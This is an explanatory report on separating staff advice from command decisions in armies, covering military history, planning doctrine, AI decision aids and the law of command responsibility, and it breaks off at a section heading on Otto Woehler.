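# AI Decision Aids and the Separation of Advice from Decision in Military Command

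## How commanders and staffs divide the work

Armed forces divide the work of running a unit between a commander and a staff. The commander decides what the unit will do and gives the orders. The staff gathers information, works out the options, advises the commander on them and writes the orders. The commander answers for the result, including the staff's mistakes. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does part of the staff's work. It picks out possible targets in drone video, ranks them, and drafts plans for a headquarters to consider. Armies wrote their rules on advice and accountability with human advisers in mind, and it is an open question how well they work when some of the advice comes from a machine.

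Command is the lawful authority to give binding orders to a military unit, together with responsibility for that unit. Under *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's basic doctrine on the subject, only an individual can hold command. A commander differs from a staff officer in having the legal power to enforce orders, though the staff officer may have the same rank and know more about the problem. The staff inform, advise and plan for the commander, and issue orders only in the commander's name.

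In December 1950 General Matthew Ridgway took over the US Eighth Army after its commander died in a jeep accident. Chinese forces had pushed the army back south of the 38th parallel. In a memoir that the Army reprints in its doctrine, Ridgway recalled his plan for the first days. He would get General MacArthur's view of the situation, hear the staff's appraisal, and then visit every commander in his battle area to form his own opinion. He would wait until then to make "the big decision", whether to hold or to attack.

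If the staff had urged Ridgway to attack, that would have been a recommendation, which is advice that proposes a particular choice and binds nobody until someone with authority adopts it. Ridgway himself made a decision, which is a choice by a person with authority that commits the force to act. An order is the binding instruction that conveys a decision to subordinates. A commander who adopts a recommendation turns it into a decision by approving it.

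### Why armies came to need staffs

An eighteenth-century general could often see the whole battlefield, and a few aides could carry his orders across it. In 1805, Napoleon's army marched about 200,000 men from the Channel coast to the Danube in seven corps, on separate roads. No one person could plan the routes, food and timing. Napoleon made the decisions, and Louis-Alexandre Berthier, his chief of staff for most of the years from 1796 to 1814, ran a headquarters whose sections had fixed duties and turned those decisions into written orders for the corps. After Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena in 1806, Prussia trained a body of professional general staff officers to advise its senior commanders. In the Prussian and later the German army, the chief of staff of a large formation shared responsibility for the commander's decisions until the late 1930s. Armies can therefore choose whether to hold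 the commander alone responsible.

The numbered sections of a modern staff come from the French system, which the American force in France copied during the First World War. The U.S. Army's field manual on commanders and staffs, *FM 6-0* (2014), lists them as 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for logistics, 5 for plans, 6 for signals, 8 for finance and 9 for civil affairs. A letter before the number shows the level of the unit. The G-2 is the intelligence officer of a unit under a general, and the S-2 does the same job in a smaller unit such as a brigade or battalion.

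### What a staff officer may do

Under the 2014 manual, all staff sections inform and advise the commander, make recommendations, prepare plans and orders, assess how operations are going, supervise the work in their own field, and consult the unit's military lawyers. Each section also keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated assessment of the situation from its own specialty. A logistics officer's estimate, for instance, would include how many days of fuel the unit has left. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the Army's experience from operations and training, regards these estimates as the key to timely decisions.

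Under the U.S. Army manual of 2014, staff officers also owe the commander honest and independent views, and they must put in full effort even if they expect a rejection. Once the commander has decided, they carry out the decision even if they argued against it.

Commanders keep the key decisions and hand routine ones to staff members they trust, who act in the commander's name within set limits. The manual separates advising from deciding even in meetings. A working group of staff officers analyses, coordinates and recommends, while a board of staff officers has authority from the commander to decide on a particular matter. The same people could sit in both, so an observer might not be able to tell which meeting it was.

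Commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for the outcome. In the words of the 2014 manual, "The final decision, as well as the final responsibility, remains with the commander." Under the U.S. Army doctrine of 2019, commanders who delegate also still answer to their superiors for the mission, the lives of their soldiers and the use of resources. If a commander authorises a logistics officer to reroute supply convoys and one of them drives into an ambush, the officer may have to explain the choice of road and may face discipline for it, but the commander still has to answer for the loss.

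This report uses "command accountability" for the institutional rule that a commander answers for everything the unit does or fails to do, whether or not the commander is personally at fault. It differs from command responsibility, a criminal law doctrine about superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Military writers often use "responsibility" for both the duty and answering for it. Small Wars Journal's *Commandership*, an essay on how commanders differ from other officers, distinguishes the two by treating accountability as the means by which the Army and the nation enforce responsibility. The essay says that a commander can delegate authority but not accountability.

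The Army replaced the 2014 manual in May 2022. Stenson (2022), in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, reported that its planning chapters had moved to a separate book, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). The new FM 6-0, the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2022), covers the people, processes, networks and command posts through which commanders control their forces. The 2019 doctrine, which ranks above the field manuals, also contains the rule on final responsibility, so the rule does not depend on one edition of a field manual.

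NATO headquarters work in a similar way, partly because the Army's 2019 doctrine implements a NATO agreement on the command of allied land forces. According to the handbook of CIMIC-COE, a NATO-accredited centre for civil-military cooperation, units up to corps level use the APP-28 planning procedure, while higher land headquarters typically use the alliance's Comprehensive Operations Planning Directive. Member states also have national procedures.

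NATO differs more in the authority its commanders hold. Member states keep full command of the troops they lend and give NATO commanders only narrower powers to direct those troops. A Dutch battalion under a Polish general is therefore accountable both to the NATO headquarters above it and to The Hague.

### Seven steps from mission to order

When there is time to plan, a US Army headquarters uses the military decision-making process. It begins with a mission, usually in an order from a higher headquarters, and ends with an order to subordinate units. In between, the staff develops and compares several candidate plans, called courses of action, before the commander chooses. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army handbook of lessons learned, presents the steps in the order below. The example used here is a brigade of a few thousand soldiers that has to cross a river and seize a road junction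 on the far side by the next morning.

| Step | What happens at the river | Advice or decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | The order arrives from division. The staff collects maps and updates its estimates. The commander sets the time available for planning. | Preparation, with a small decision about time |
| 2. Mission analysis | The intelligence officer plots the enemy's guns, and the engineer reports the depth of the water. The staff drafts a statement of the mission, which the commander approves along with guidance for the plan. | Advice, then a decision about what the task is |
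| 3. Course of action development | The staff drafts two plans: wade a ford in the north, or build a floating bridge in the south. | Advice |
| 4. Course of action analysis | The staff war-games each plan, move by move, against the enemy's likely reactions. | Advice |
| 5. Course of action comparison | The staff scores the plans against the same criteria and recommends the ford. | Advice, in the form of a recommendation |
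| 6. Course of action approval | The commander hears the case for the ford and chooses the bridge. | Decision |
| 7. Orders production, dissemination and transition | The staff writes the order for the bridge, the commander approves the text, and the staff sends it out and briefs those who will carry it out. | Staff work that carries the decision, binding on the commander's authority |

In step five, the staff often compares plans using a small table of scores. Suppose it uses three criteria (speed, safety from enemy fire, and surprise) and gives the better plan a 1 and the worse plan a 2 on each, so the lowest total wins. The bridge is faster, but the ford is safer and more likely to surprise the enemy. With equal weights, the ford scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the bridge 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the staff recommends the ford. If speed counts three times as much, the ford scores 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 and the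 bridge 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so the staff recommends the bridge.

The river is the same in both sums. Whoever sets the weights judges how much danger to the soldiers an earlier arrival is worth, so a commander who never looks at the weights leaves that judgement to the staff. In the example, division needed tanks at the junction early, so the commander overruled the staff, in effect giving speed a heavier weight.

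Planning time in operations and training is often extremely limited, according to the *Military Decisionmaking Process* handbook, and units then skip steps in the full sequence. The 2019 doctrine also allows a quicker, "intuitive" way of deciding. An experienced commander recognises a familiar pattern and settles on an acceptable plan without comparing several to find the best. If time permits, the staff then checks that the plan is feasible, so its advice comes after the commander's choice and serves to catch mistakes.

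Commanders keep making decisions after the order goes out. Under *FM 3-0* (2022), the Army's manual on operations, the commander and staff continue to assess the situation and revise the plan through fragmentary orders, which are short orders that change part of an earlier one. If the river rises overnight and the engineer reports that the bridge will not hold, the brigade repeats the same exchange between staff and commander in a shorter form.

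### AI decision aids

An AI decision aid, also called an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) in the literature, is software that uses AI to give military decision-makers analysis or recommendations. It uses much of the same information as a staff, including drone video, satellite images, intercepted communications, reports from units, maps, weather and supply data. Some of this software recognises objects in pictures, and some uses large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, to summarise reports and write drafts. The output may be a mark on a map with a probability beside it, a forecast, a ranked list or a complete draft plan.

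At the river, one program could mark suspected gun positions and another could forecast the depth of the water at the ford. A third could generate a dozen courses of action instead of the two the staff had time for, score them all, and draft the order. These tasks fall in steps two to five and step seven, where the staff does most of the work. The commander remains responsible for step six, at least formally.

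Headquarters have used computers since long before AI decision aids, but the newer software is used for a different kind of question. The U.S. Army's July 2019 doctrine separates the science of war, such as movement rates and fuel consumption, which people can reduce to numbers and tables, from the art of war, which includes uncertainty about the enemy. The Army wants commanders to give most of their attention to the art. A program that adds up fuel deals with the science, while one that predicts where the enemy will counter-attack or ranks targets by importance deals with the art, even though its output is still a number. The same doctrine assigns tacit knowledge, the unwritten feel for nuance and workarounds that comes from experience, to individuals and not to technology. It was published before headquarters had language models that could draft a plan.

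An AI decision aid gives its output to a person, and that output binds nobody until someone with authority adopts it. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two can use the same underlying program. Image-recognition software that marks a tank on a headquarters screen, where an officer still has to order the strike, could also steer a munition onto the tank.

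## What makes advice different from a decision

When the staff recommended crossing the river at the ford and the commander chose the bridge, anyone in the room could tell who was advising and who was deciding. Had the commander chosen the ford, an observer could not have told whether the commander had weighed the two plans or simply approved the recommendation. A useful distinction between advice and decision must also apply when the commander agrees with the staff. Five conditions let an outsider check whether the two were separate.

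| Condition | What an inspector would look for | Formal or practical |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: the adviser cannot bind the force | Rules on who may issue which orders | Formal |
| Refusal: the commander can say no at tolerable cost | Time to choose again, a workable alternative, no penalty for disagreeing | Practical |
| Understanding: the commander knows enough to have a reason for accepting | The commander can give the main ground for the choice and name a fact that would have changed it | Practical |
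| Answerability: the adviser answers for the quality of the advice | A written duty, and cases in which somebody looked into bad advice | A formal duty that depends on enforcement |
| Record: a record shows who did what | Entries, made at the time, on who proposed, who decided and what they knew | A formal requirement that depends on honest record-keeping |

An army can secure the authority condition with a regulation, but a real ability to refuse is harder to guarantee. If the brigade must move in twenty minutes and the staff has worked out only the ford plan, the commander can legally reject it but has nothing to put in its place. Career worries also discourage refusal, because a commander who overrules the staff and loses a battalion has to explain both the loss and the overruling.

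A commander can understand a plan without matching the staff's expertise. A brigade commander who can't calculate the load on a floating bridge can reasonably rely on the engineer. If the commander knows that the engineer measured the current that afternoon, and that the bridge fails when the current exceeds a certain speed, the commander has a reason to accept this particular plan. A commander who knows only that the engineer favors the bridge also has a reason, but it would support anything the engineer proposed.

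Commanders also get most of their facts from the staff, so poor staff work makes it harder for them to judge the staff's advice. Meyer (2018), in *Army Staff Doctrine Development toward Mission Command*, cited reports from US Army trainers for the 2016 fiscal year. In one, 98 of 302 observations about needed improvements concerned the running of operations, the task under which staffs support the commander. Another described poor staff estimates that limited commanders' ability to decide. The figures count only what trainers chose to record, so they are not a failure rate. Meyer blamed much of the poor staff work on Army manuals, which since the 1970s had focused increasingly on the commander and given staff officers little specific guidance on their duties.

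### The German chief of staff

The joint responsibility of Prussian and German chiefs of staff deliberately blurred the line between advice and decision. Princes and noblemen commanded armies by right of birth, often without training, so army reformers wanted professionals beside them. August von Gneisenau, who became chief of the general staff in 1813, established the chief of staff's right to take part in command by advising the commander up to the moment of decision. The commander had to listen to this advice but kept sole authority to decide.

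In important cases, a German chief of staff at corps level or above could also put in writing any opinion that differed from the commander's order, but then had to carry out the order with full energy. Westphal (1948), a former chief of staff to the German commander-in-chief in the west, described this practice for US Army historians in *Training and Development of German General Staff Officers*. The written opinion was not binding, but it left a record of the chief's advice.

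Hans von Seeckt, a leading chief of staff of the First World War, thought that a commander and his chief of staff should settle disagreements in private and come out with one decision. He said that by evening neither would remember who had given in. Westphal likewise expected the chief of staff to keep his arguments with the commander secret for good. This presented a united front to the troops, but in ordinary cases it left no record that could show how much of the decision was the commander's.

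During the First World War, the supreme command dealt directly with the chiefs of staff. It held them, rather than their commanders, accountable for failures, and it replaced them without going through the commanders. Karl von Einem led the Third Army from September 1914 to the armistice, and the supreme command replaced five of his chiefs without consulting him. Einem still formally held command, but it was risky to overrule an adviser who dealt directly with the supreme command.

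Joint responsibility ended in 1938 or early 1939. Ludwig Beck, chief of the army general staff, had ordered a review that found the right had never existed in writing, but he declined a proposal to make the commander solely accountable. His successor, Franz Halder, dropped joint responsibility from the new wartime manual, so the chief of staff answered only inside the army, for the quality of the advice. Allied courts still tried German staff officers after 1945.

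Westphal would have kept the chief of staff's right to record dissent in army groups and independent theatres, to restrain the commander's "unbridled will". He wanted chiefs to use it only when the survival of the force was at stake, since frequent use would weaken it. He had spent years as a chief of staff and was defending a privilege of his own profession. But he also reported that in the second half of the war some commanders, mostly of divisions and corps, relied so heavily on their chiefs that the chiefs became dominant without seeking to. He regarded these cases as exceptions. They occurred after the army had made the commander solely responsible, so the new rule had not guaranteed that the commander made the decisions.

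### Hentsch at the Marne

On the morning of 8 September 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, was in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from the First Army near Paris. He was formally a staff officer himself and issued orders in the Kaiser's name. Wireless messages took eight hours or more, and for two days he had heard nothing from the First or Second Army. A gap of about 30 miles had opened between them, and British troops were marching into it. Moltke stayed in Luxembourg and sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, the head of an intelligence section, to visit five armies by car.

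Herwig recounts in *The Marne, 1914* (2020) that Moltke gave Hentsch the instructions orally and that neither man made notes of their last talk. Hentsch told a captain in the car that he would have liked written orders. He feared becoming the scapegoat.

That evening Hentsch and the commander of the Second Army, Karl von Bülow, agreed that the First Army was in serious danger. Hentsch said he had full power to order it back. The next morning, after Hentsch had left, Bülow read an airman's report of five enemy columns advancing towards the gap and ordered his own army to retreat.

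Hentsch reached First Army headquarters shortly before noon. Its commander, Alexander von Kluck, was two or three hundred metres away, but Hentsch and Kluck's chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, did not send for him. Kuhl protested that the army was about to turn the French flank. Hentsch answered that the Second Army was nothing but "cinders", ordered a retreat in the name of the supreme command, and drew the lines of march on Kuhl's map in charcoal. Kuhl afterwards told Kluck, who issued the order.

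Hentsch therefore advised Bülow, who could have ignored him, but gave Kuhl an order at the next headquarters. Hentsch, a lieutenant colonel, was speaking for the supreme command, and historians still disagree about whether he had the right to do so.

In 1917, an inquiry that Hentsch had requested in 1914 examined his conduct. *The Hentsch Inquiry* (Edmonds, 2024, reprinted from a 1922 article) gives the finding in full. The inquiry found that if the right wing had already begun to retreat, Hentsch was to direct the movement so as to close the gap, and could give binding instructions to do so. Bülow's order to retreat had met that condition, so the inquiry cleared Hentsch. Hentsch described his powers more broadly, writing that he could order the whole army back "in case of necessity", which made his own judgement of the situation sufficient.

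In the inquiry, the general staff was judging one of its own officers. Kuhl testified that Hentsch had not exceeded his authority. This carries some weight because Hentsch had overruled him, but Kuhl also had his own reason to say it, since he should have refused to comply if Hentsch had lacked the authority.

Herwig thinks Moltke most likely did authorize Hentsch to start a withdrawal if the First Army's position made one necessary. He holds Bülow responsible for setting off the German retreat and Hentsch for forcing the First Army to join it. The German official history blamed Hentsch for throwing away a victory. Peyton March, the US Army's chief of staff, was amazed that senior generals had obeyed an unknown lieutenant colonel "far exceeding his authority". In *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914*, von Kluck (1920) insisted that the supreme command had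 imposed the retreat on him. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, an essay on German command methods, leaves the question of Hentsch's authority open.

The documents are unlikely to settle the question. The only one from the time is Hentsch's report of 15 September, and he was not a reliable witness. On his return he had told Moltke that the First Army had already issued orders to withdraw and that he had only steered the movement. Herwig calls this version disingenuous.

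Custom also left unclear whether a liaison officer was giving advice or an order. In the war of 1870–71, according to Edmonds, liaison officers from supreme headquarters could give orders in the chief's name if necessary. Yet the officers Moltke sent to the Sixth Army in 1914 had no power to direct it, and the Kaiser warned one of them not to let his "suggestions" sound like an "order". In a HistoryNet essay, even the word "recommendation" appears in quotation marks when applied to what Hentsch told the two armies.

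Herwig argues that, whatever Hentsch's powers were, Kluck and Kuhl should have demanded written orders. A reply would have taken two days, long enough to finish the battle, so on that view they risked little by refusing. But if the Second Army really was in cinders, the First Army could have lost its left flank in those two days, and Kuhl believed what he heard. He had aircraft and could have sent an officer to check at Bülow's headquarters, less than sixty kilometres away. He did not, and the First Army broke off its attack because of a phrase that Herwig calls unsubstantiated.

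### Orders the commander has not read

A headquarters sends out more orders than one person can read, so staff officers sign many of them "for the commander", and the units that receive them must still obey. Armies try to limit the subjects on which staff may sign. Under the German wartime manual that Westphal summarised, a chief of staff could sign papers that contained no final decision and were not of basic importance. In Meyer's account, a US chief of staff who stands in for the commander cannot make a major change of direction without going back to the commander.

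Suppose enemy guns hit the bridge site while the brigade commander is asleep, and the operations officer sends an order "for the commander" moving the crossing to the ford. If the commander had said before going to bed to use the ford if the bridge failed, the officer is carrying out the commander's decision. If the commander had let the officer choose between crossing sites, the officer has made the decision under delegated authority. Without either instruction, the officer has made a decision that belonged to the commander, and the battalions cannot tell this from the text of the order.

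If a commander wakes after an order has gone out, reads it and lets it stand, the order becomes the commander's decision as long as the brigade can still turn back. Once half the brigade's tanks have crossed a ford, the commander may have little left to approve.

### The commander who always agrees

A brigade commander who approves all 200 recommendations received in a year may no longer be deciding, even if the commander signs each order personally and the staff never issues one without approval.

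A commander who approves every recommendation may still be making the decisions, because the record of approvals can miss earlier rejections. The commander may give such clear guidance at the start of planning that the staff drops unwelcome plans early. Or the chief of staff may see the commander frown in the corridor and withdraw a proposal before the briefing.

The significance of unbroken agreement also depends on the quality of the staff. Suppose that one recommendation in a hundred has a serious flaw, that flaws occur independently, and that an attentive commander rejects every flawed recommendation and accepts all the others. The chance that the commander approves all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If one in twenty is flawed, the chance is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. An inspector therefore needs a separate estimate of how often the staff is wrong to interpret a year of unbroken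 agreement, which is unremarkable with a superb staff but very suspicious with an ordinary one.

The difference between advice and a decision depends on whether the commander would have refused a bad recommendation, and the most direct way to find out is to present one. During an exercise, the umpires could have the staff brief a plan whose fuel figures show that the tanks would run out before reaching the road junction. Psychologists have tested people's deference to machines in much the same way. Catching the error shows only that the commander was paying attention that day, perhaps because exercises make people suspicious. Missing several such errors would be strong evidence that the commander does not reliably refuse bad recommendations.

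In real operations an inspector would have to rely on weaker signs, such as whether the commander's questions ever sent the staff back to do more work, or whether a risky plan got more time than a routine one. A short written reason would help if the commander wrote it before the result was known and it referred to something particular about the plan. "Safest route" could be written about almost any plan, so a note that the guns covering the ford had moved that afternoon would be better evidence, especially if the commander had asked about them.

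A commander who decided in January to follow the staff's advice, believing the staff to be better at these choices, made one decision, which was to delegate. The staff then made the other 200. Delegating was possibly wise, and an army may allow it for supply routes. But where the army's rules reserve a choice to the commander, the arrangement breaks those rules even if all 200 choices turn out well. The commander remains accountable for every choice, but the army has lost the second judgement it was counting on.

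### Is the separation worth keeping?

On 5 June 1944 General Dwight Eisenhower wrote a note to use if the Normandy landings failed. He wrote that the troops had done all they could and that any blame was "mine alone". Thousands of people had worked on the plan, but the Allied governments would have had one person to hold to account. Small Wars Journal's essay on command, which reprints the note, also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's observation that people think more carefully and self-critically when they know they will have to explain themselves. If that holds for commanders, making one person answerable should improve the decision as well as make it easier to assign blame. Haidt's observation also supports making advisers explain their advice.

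The separation can make advice franker. A staff officer who is not responsible for the decision can attack the commander's favourite plan without having to lead the alternative. Joint responsibility gives advisers a stronger motive to speak up, but also a motive to write advice that protects them on the record. The separation also protects unity of command, the principle that a unit takes its orders from one commander. At the German First Army's headquarters on 9 September 1914, the lowest-ranking of the three main figures settled the question of retreat while the commander was a few hundred metres away.

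A sceptic can reply that the separation of advice from decision was always partly a fiction. If advisers often made the decisions that commanders signed, perhaps the signature never meant much. Trained chiefs of staff in effect ran the armies of princes, Kluck learned from his own chief of staff that his army was to retreat, and Westphal saw commanders rely on their chiefs even after the rules made the commander solely responsible.

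The history is sound, but it does not show that the separation is useless. Einem resented having no say in the loss of his chiefs of staff because he expected a commander to have one. The inquiry into Hentsch made sense only because it mattered whether he had the authority to give an order. Armies can also repair a weak separation by allowing more time, asking for a second plan or requiring a written reason. If they do not, and the commander could neither refuse nor understand the advice, holding the commander answerable means punishing the commander for someone else's choice. Anyone who defends the separation in a particular headquarters therefore has to show that its commander could have refused the advice and knew enough to recognize when to refuse it.

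## What the law asks of those who order and those who advise

Commanders are accountable for their units even when they are not personally at fault, but a criminal court needs proof of what each defendant did or failed to do, and what they knew. A court can therefore acquit a commander whose unit committed serious crimes, or imprison a staff officer for drafting an order that someone else signed.

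Suppose the brigade at the river has shelled a grain warehouse near the ford. The intelligence officer marked it as an ammunition store, the artillery officer recommended shelling it, the operations officer drafted the order, and the brigade commander signed it. The warehouse held no ammunition, and the shells killed thirty people who had taken shelter inside.

A prosecutor could bring a case on four grounds. Anyone who orders a crime is liable for ordering it. A superior can be liable for subordinates' crimes under command responsibility. Planners and advisers can be liable for taking part in a crime, either as accomplices or as principals, who are treated as having committed it themselves. Military codes also punish soldiers who neglect their duties, even when nobody has committed a war crime.

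The main modern text on the three international grounds is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The rules on planning and carrying out attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to either treaty, although it accepts some of the protocol's rules as binding custom. It tries its soldiers under the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

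### Ordering a crime

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who orders a crime is liable if the crime occurs or is attempted. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that the person giving the order needs authority over the recipient but does not need to hold formal command. An operations officer who signs "for the commander" can therefore be guilty of ordering a crime.

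The person must also have the required state of mind. Under Article 30, the ICC's general rule is that defendants must mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the attacker must intentionally direct the attack at them. A brigade commander who knew about the families in the warehouse and shelled it to frighten the town would meet that requirement, but one who sincerely believed it held ammunition would not.

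The case is harder when a commander has heard that families might be inside and fires without checking. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the ICTY held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. The ICC probably would not convict a reckless commander, because Article 30 of its statute leaves little room for convictions based on recklessness.

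A subordinate who carries out a criminal order can rarely use the order as an excuse. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses a war crime only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey it, the subordinate did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. A gun crew given only map coordinates will usually meet all three conditions.

Commanders also receive orders and pass them on. Two American trials at Nuremberg dealt with German generals and their staffs. The defendants in the Hostage case, which ended in February 1948, had served in headquarters in the Balkans and Norway. Those in the High Command case, which ended that October, were field commanders and officers of Hitler's supreme headquarters. *The German High Command Trial* (1949), published by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, reprints the judges' test for convicting a field commander who passed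 on an order from above. Either the order had to be "criminal upon its face", or the prosecution had to show that the commander knew it was criminal. Otherwise, he could presume that someone higher up had settled its legality.

The presumption did not protect commanders who passed on the Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order of 1941 without safeguards. The order removed Soviet civilians from the jurisdiction of the military courts and left their punishment to officers in the field. The judges held these commanders criminally responsible because the order's wording would lead to illegal killings. They also allowed high commanders to presume that responsible subordinates would carry out details lawfully. Both presumptions concern orders passed down the chain of command, so neither covers a recommendation sent up to a commander, who has to judge it before it becomes an order.

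### Command responsibility

A commander can be liable for crimes that he or she never ordered or wanted. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* has one rule for military commanders, including people who effectively act as commanders, and another for all other superiors. Against a military commander, the prosecution has to prove five things:

1. Forces under the commander committed a crime that the ICC can try.
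2. The commander had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over those forces.
3. The commander knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.
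5. The crime was a result of the commander's failure to exercise control properly. Judges disagree about how close this link must be.

The knowledge test is more lenient for non-military superiors, such as a minister in charge of a police force. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Some commentary wrongly applies this test to army officers, an easy mistake to make because a legal database prints the paragraph on non-military superiors under the title *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*.

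The difference matters when a superior has not been paying attention. If a report of killings lies unopened on a general's desk for a month, a court can find that the general should have known about them. A minister who never opened the same report might escape liability, because consciously disregarding information requires some awareness of it.

Article 86 of Additional Protocol I has a third wording, under which superiors are responsible if they had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing a crime or was about to. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards these formulas as essentially one idea, constructive knowledge, or knowledge that the law attributes to a person who ought to have had it. But according to a drafting history in an ICC record, the protocol's negotiators deliberately dropped the phrase "should have known",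 which then appeared in even the earliest drafts of Article 28. This suggests that the wordings differ in substance. Under the protocol, some warning must have reached the commander. In 2009, ICC judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, read "should have known" as imposing an active duty to find out.

Command responsibility requires superiors to take only the steps within their power, and so, as an ICRC factsheet points out, it is not strict liability. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016 of failing to stop his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic, but a majority of the appeal judges acquitted him on this point in 2018. They thought the trial judges had used hindsight to measure him against everything he might have done, and had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

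#### Effective control

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. A title is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish it. Zejnil Delalić had coordinated Bosnian forces around the town of Konjic, and the ICTY acquitted him of responsibility for crimes in a nearby prison camp. He had influence there, but the judges held that even substantial influence does not amount to effective control.

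Most staff officers are in a similar position, however much influence they have, because they cannot order the battalions or punish the battalions' soldiers on their own authority. An intelligence officer may have effective control only over the analysts in the intelligence section.

#### The need for a crime

Article 28 applies only if someone under the commander has committed a crime. If everyone in the brigade sincerely believed that the warehouse held ammunition, nobody intentionally attacked civilians, and the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for, however careless the checking was. If the intelligence officer saw the families and kept quiet, the officer may have committed a crime, and a court would ask whether the commander should have known about it.

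This requirement limits the use of command responsibility when the mistake comes from an AI decision aid, because a program cannot commit a crime under present law. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to recognise "digital subordinates". West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, considers the existing doctrines of command and state responsibility sufficient.

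### Judging a commander on the information of the time

In September 1944 Finland made peace with the Soviet Union and gave the German troops on its soil fourteen days to leave. General Lothar Rendulic's army had to withdraw through northern Norway, partly over some 1,000 kilometres of very poor road. In mid-October the high command recalled his four best mountain divisions, which cut his strength by about half. Soviet troops were pursuing him by land and had ships that could land troops behind him.

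Rendulic had the people of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost province, removed, and his troops destroyed houses, bridges, roads and ports so that the Soviet army could not use them. The Soviet pursuit never came as far as he had expected. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an army may destroy enemy property only when the necessities of war urgently require it.

The fuller text of *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report on the case, shows that the judges accepted that the destruction in Finnmark might well have been unnecessary in retrospect. But they felt obliged "to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so Rendulic could not easily have learned more. The judges acquitted him on this charge but sentenced him to twenty years for other crimes.

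Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, and it protects commanders from being judged in hindsight. It is less clear how much it protects a commander who was sincere but foolish. The judges wrote of "honest judgment", which suggests a test of sincerity. But they also asked whether the facts before Rendulic could justify the action after he had considered all the factors and possibilities, and they listed those facts at length. An honest commander who burned a province without any factual basis could hardly have passed that test.

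The same judges were much harsher on Wilhelm List, who had commanded German forces in the Balkans in 1941, and sentenced him to life in prison. His troops had shot thousands of civilians in reprisal for guerrilla attacks, and reports of the shootings had gone to his headquarters. The judges held that a commanding general cannot plead ignorance of reports sent to him, and must demand better ones if they are plainly inadequate.

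Taken together, the two rulings mean that a court gives commanders the benefit of the uncertainty they could not remove, but treats them as knowing what was in their reports or what an obvious question would have revealed. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it stated a similar rule for attacks, that commanders and planners have to base their decisions on their assessment of the information from all sources that is reasonably available to them at the time. If a drone was free to fly over the warehouse, a court could reasonably count its pictures as available, even though nobody in the brigade had asked for them.

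#### The reasonable commander

Judges need a standard for what a commander should have concluded from the available information. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. In the Galić case, the ICTY asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor preferred the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". It conceded that commanders from different armies and with different combat experience would not always agree in close cases.

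An attack that fails this standard is unlawful, but the commander is not automatically a criminal. For a conviction at the ICC, the commander must have launched the attack knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. A commander who sincerely but unreasonably expected no civilians would have broken the rules on attacks without committing that crime.

### Staff officers on trial

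In the Hostage case, the defence compared a staff officer to the clerk of a court. According to Harvard Law School's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948), the defence argued on 6 February that nobody would hold a clerk responsible for a sentence that later proved to be a miscarriage of justice. It argued that the clerk does not have to examine whether the sentence is correct, and could not do so, and that the same was true of a chief of staff.

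The judges acquitted two chiefs of staff. One was Hermann Foertsch, who had served under List, the commander sentenced to life in prison. The judges had no doubt that Foertsch knew of unlawful killings, but held that "mere knowledge of the happening of unlawful acts" did not make him guilty. He would have had to order the crimes, abet them or take a consenting part in them. They acquitted him because he had no command authority in the field, had tried to get some unlawful orders withdrawn and others softened, and had committed no act that showed criminal intent. They acquitted the other, Kurt von Geitner, on similar grounds.

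Lawyers in the High Command case then cited the Foertsch verdict to argue that the commanding general alone was responsible for crimes within a command. The judges refused to read the verdict so broadly. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, they compared the defences of the generals and the staff officers. Some generals said they had not known of orders that went out under their authority, and some staff officers said the general was solely responsible for whatever went out in his name. If the court had accepted both defences, nobody would have been responsible for some orders.

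The judges based a staff officer's liability on what he did. An idea has no effect in an army until somebody turns it into an order. A staff officer who did this for a criminal idea, or who personally acted to get the order to the units, committed a crime. A chief of staff who took no part in criminal orders or their execution was not liable for crimes in the command, because he had no authority over its units and could only bring the matter to the general's attention.

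Several defendants testified in their defense that they had toned down their superiors' wishes for the sake of legality or humanity. The judges concluded from this that officers who could soften an order could also make it worse, so "they were not mere transcribers of orders".

#### Otto Woehler

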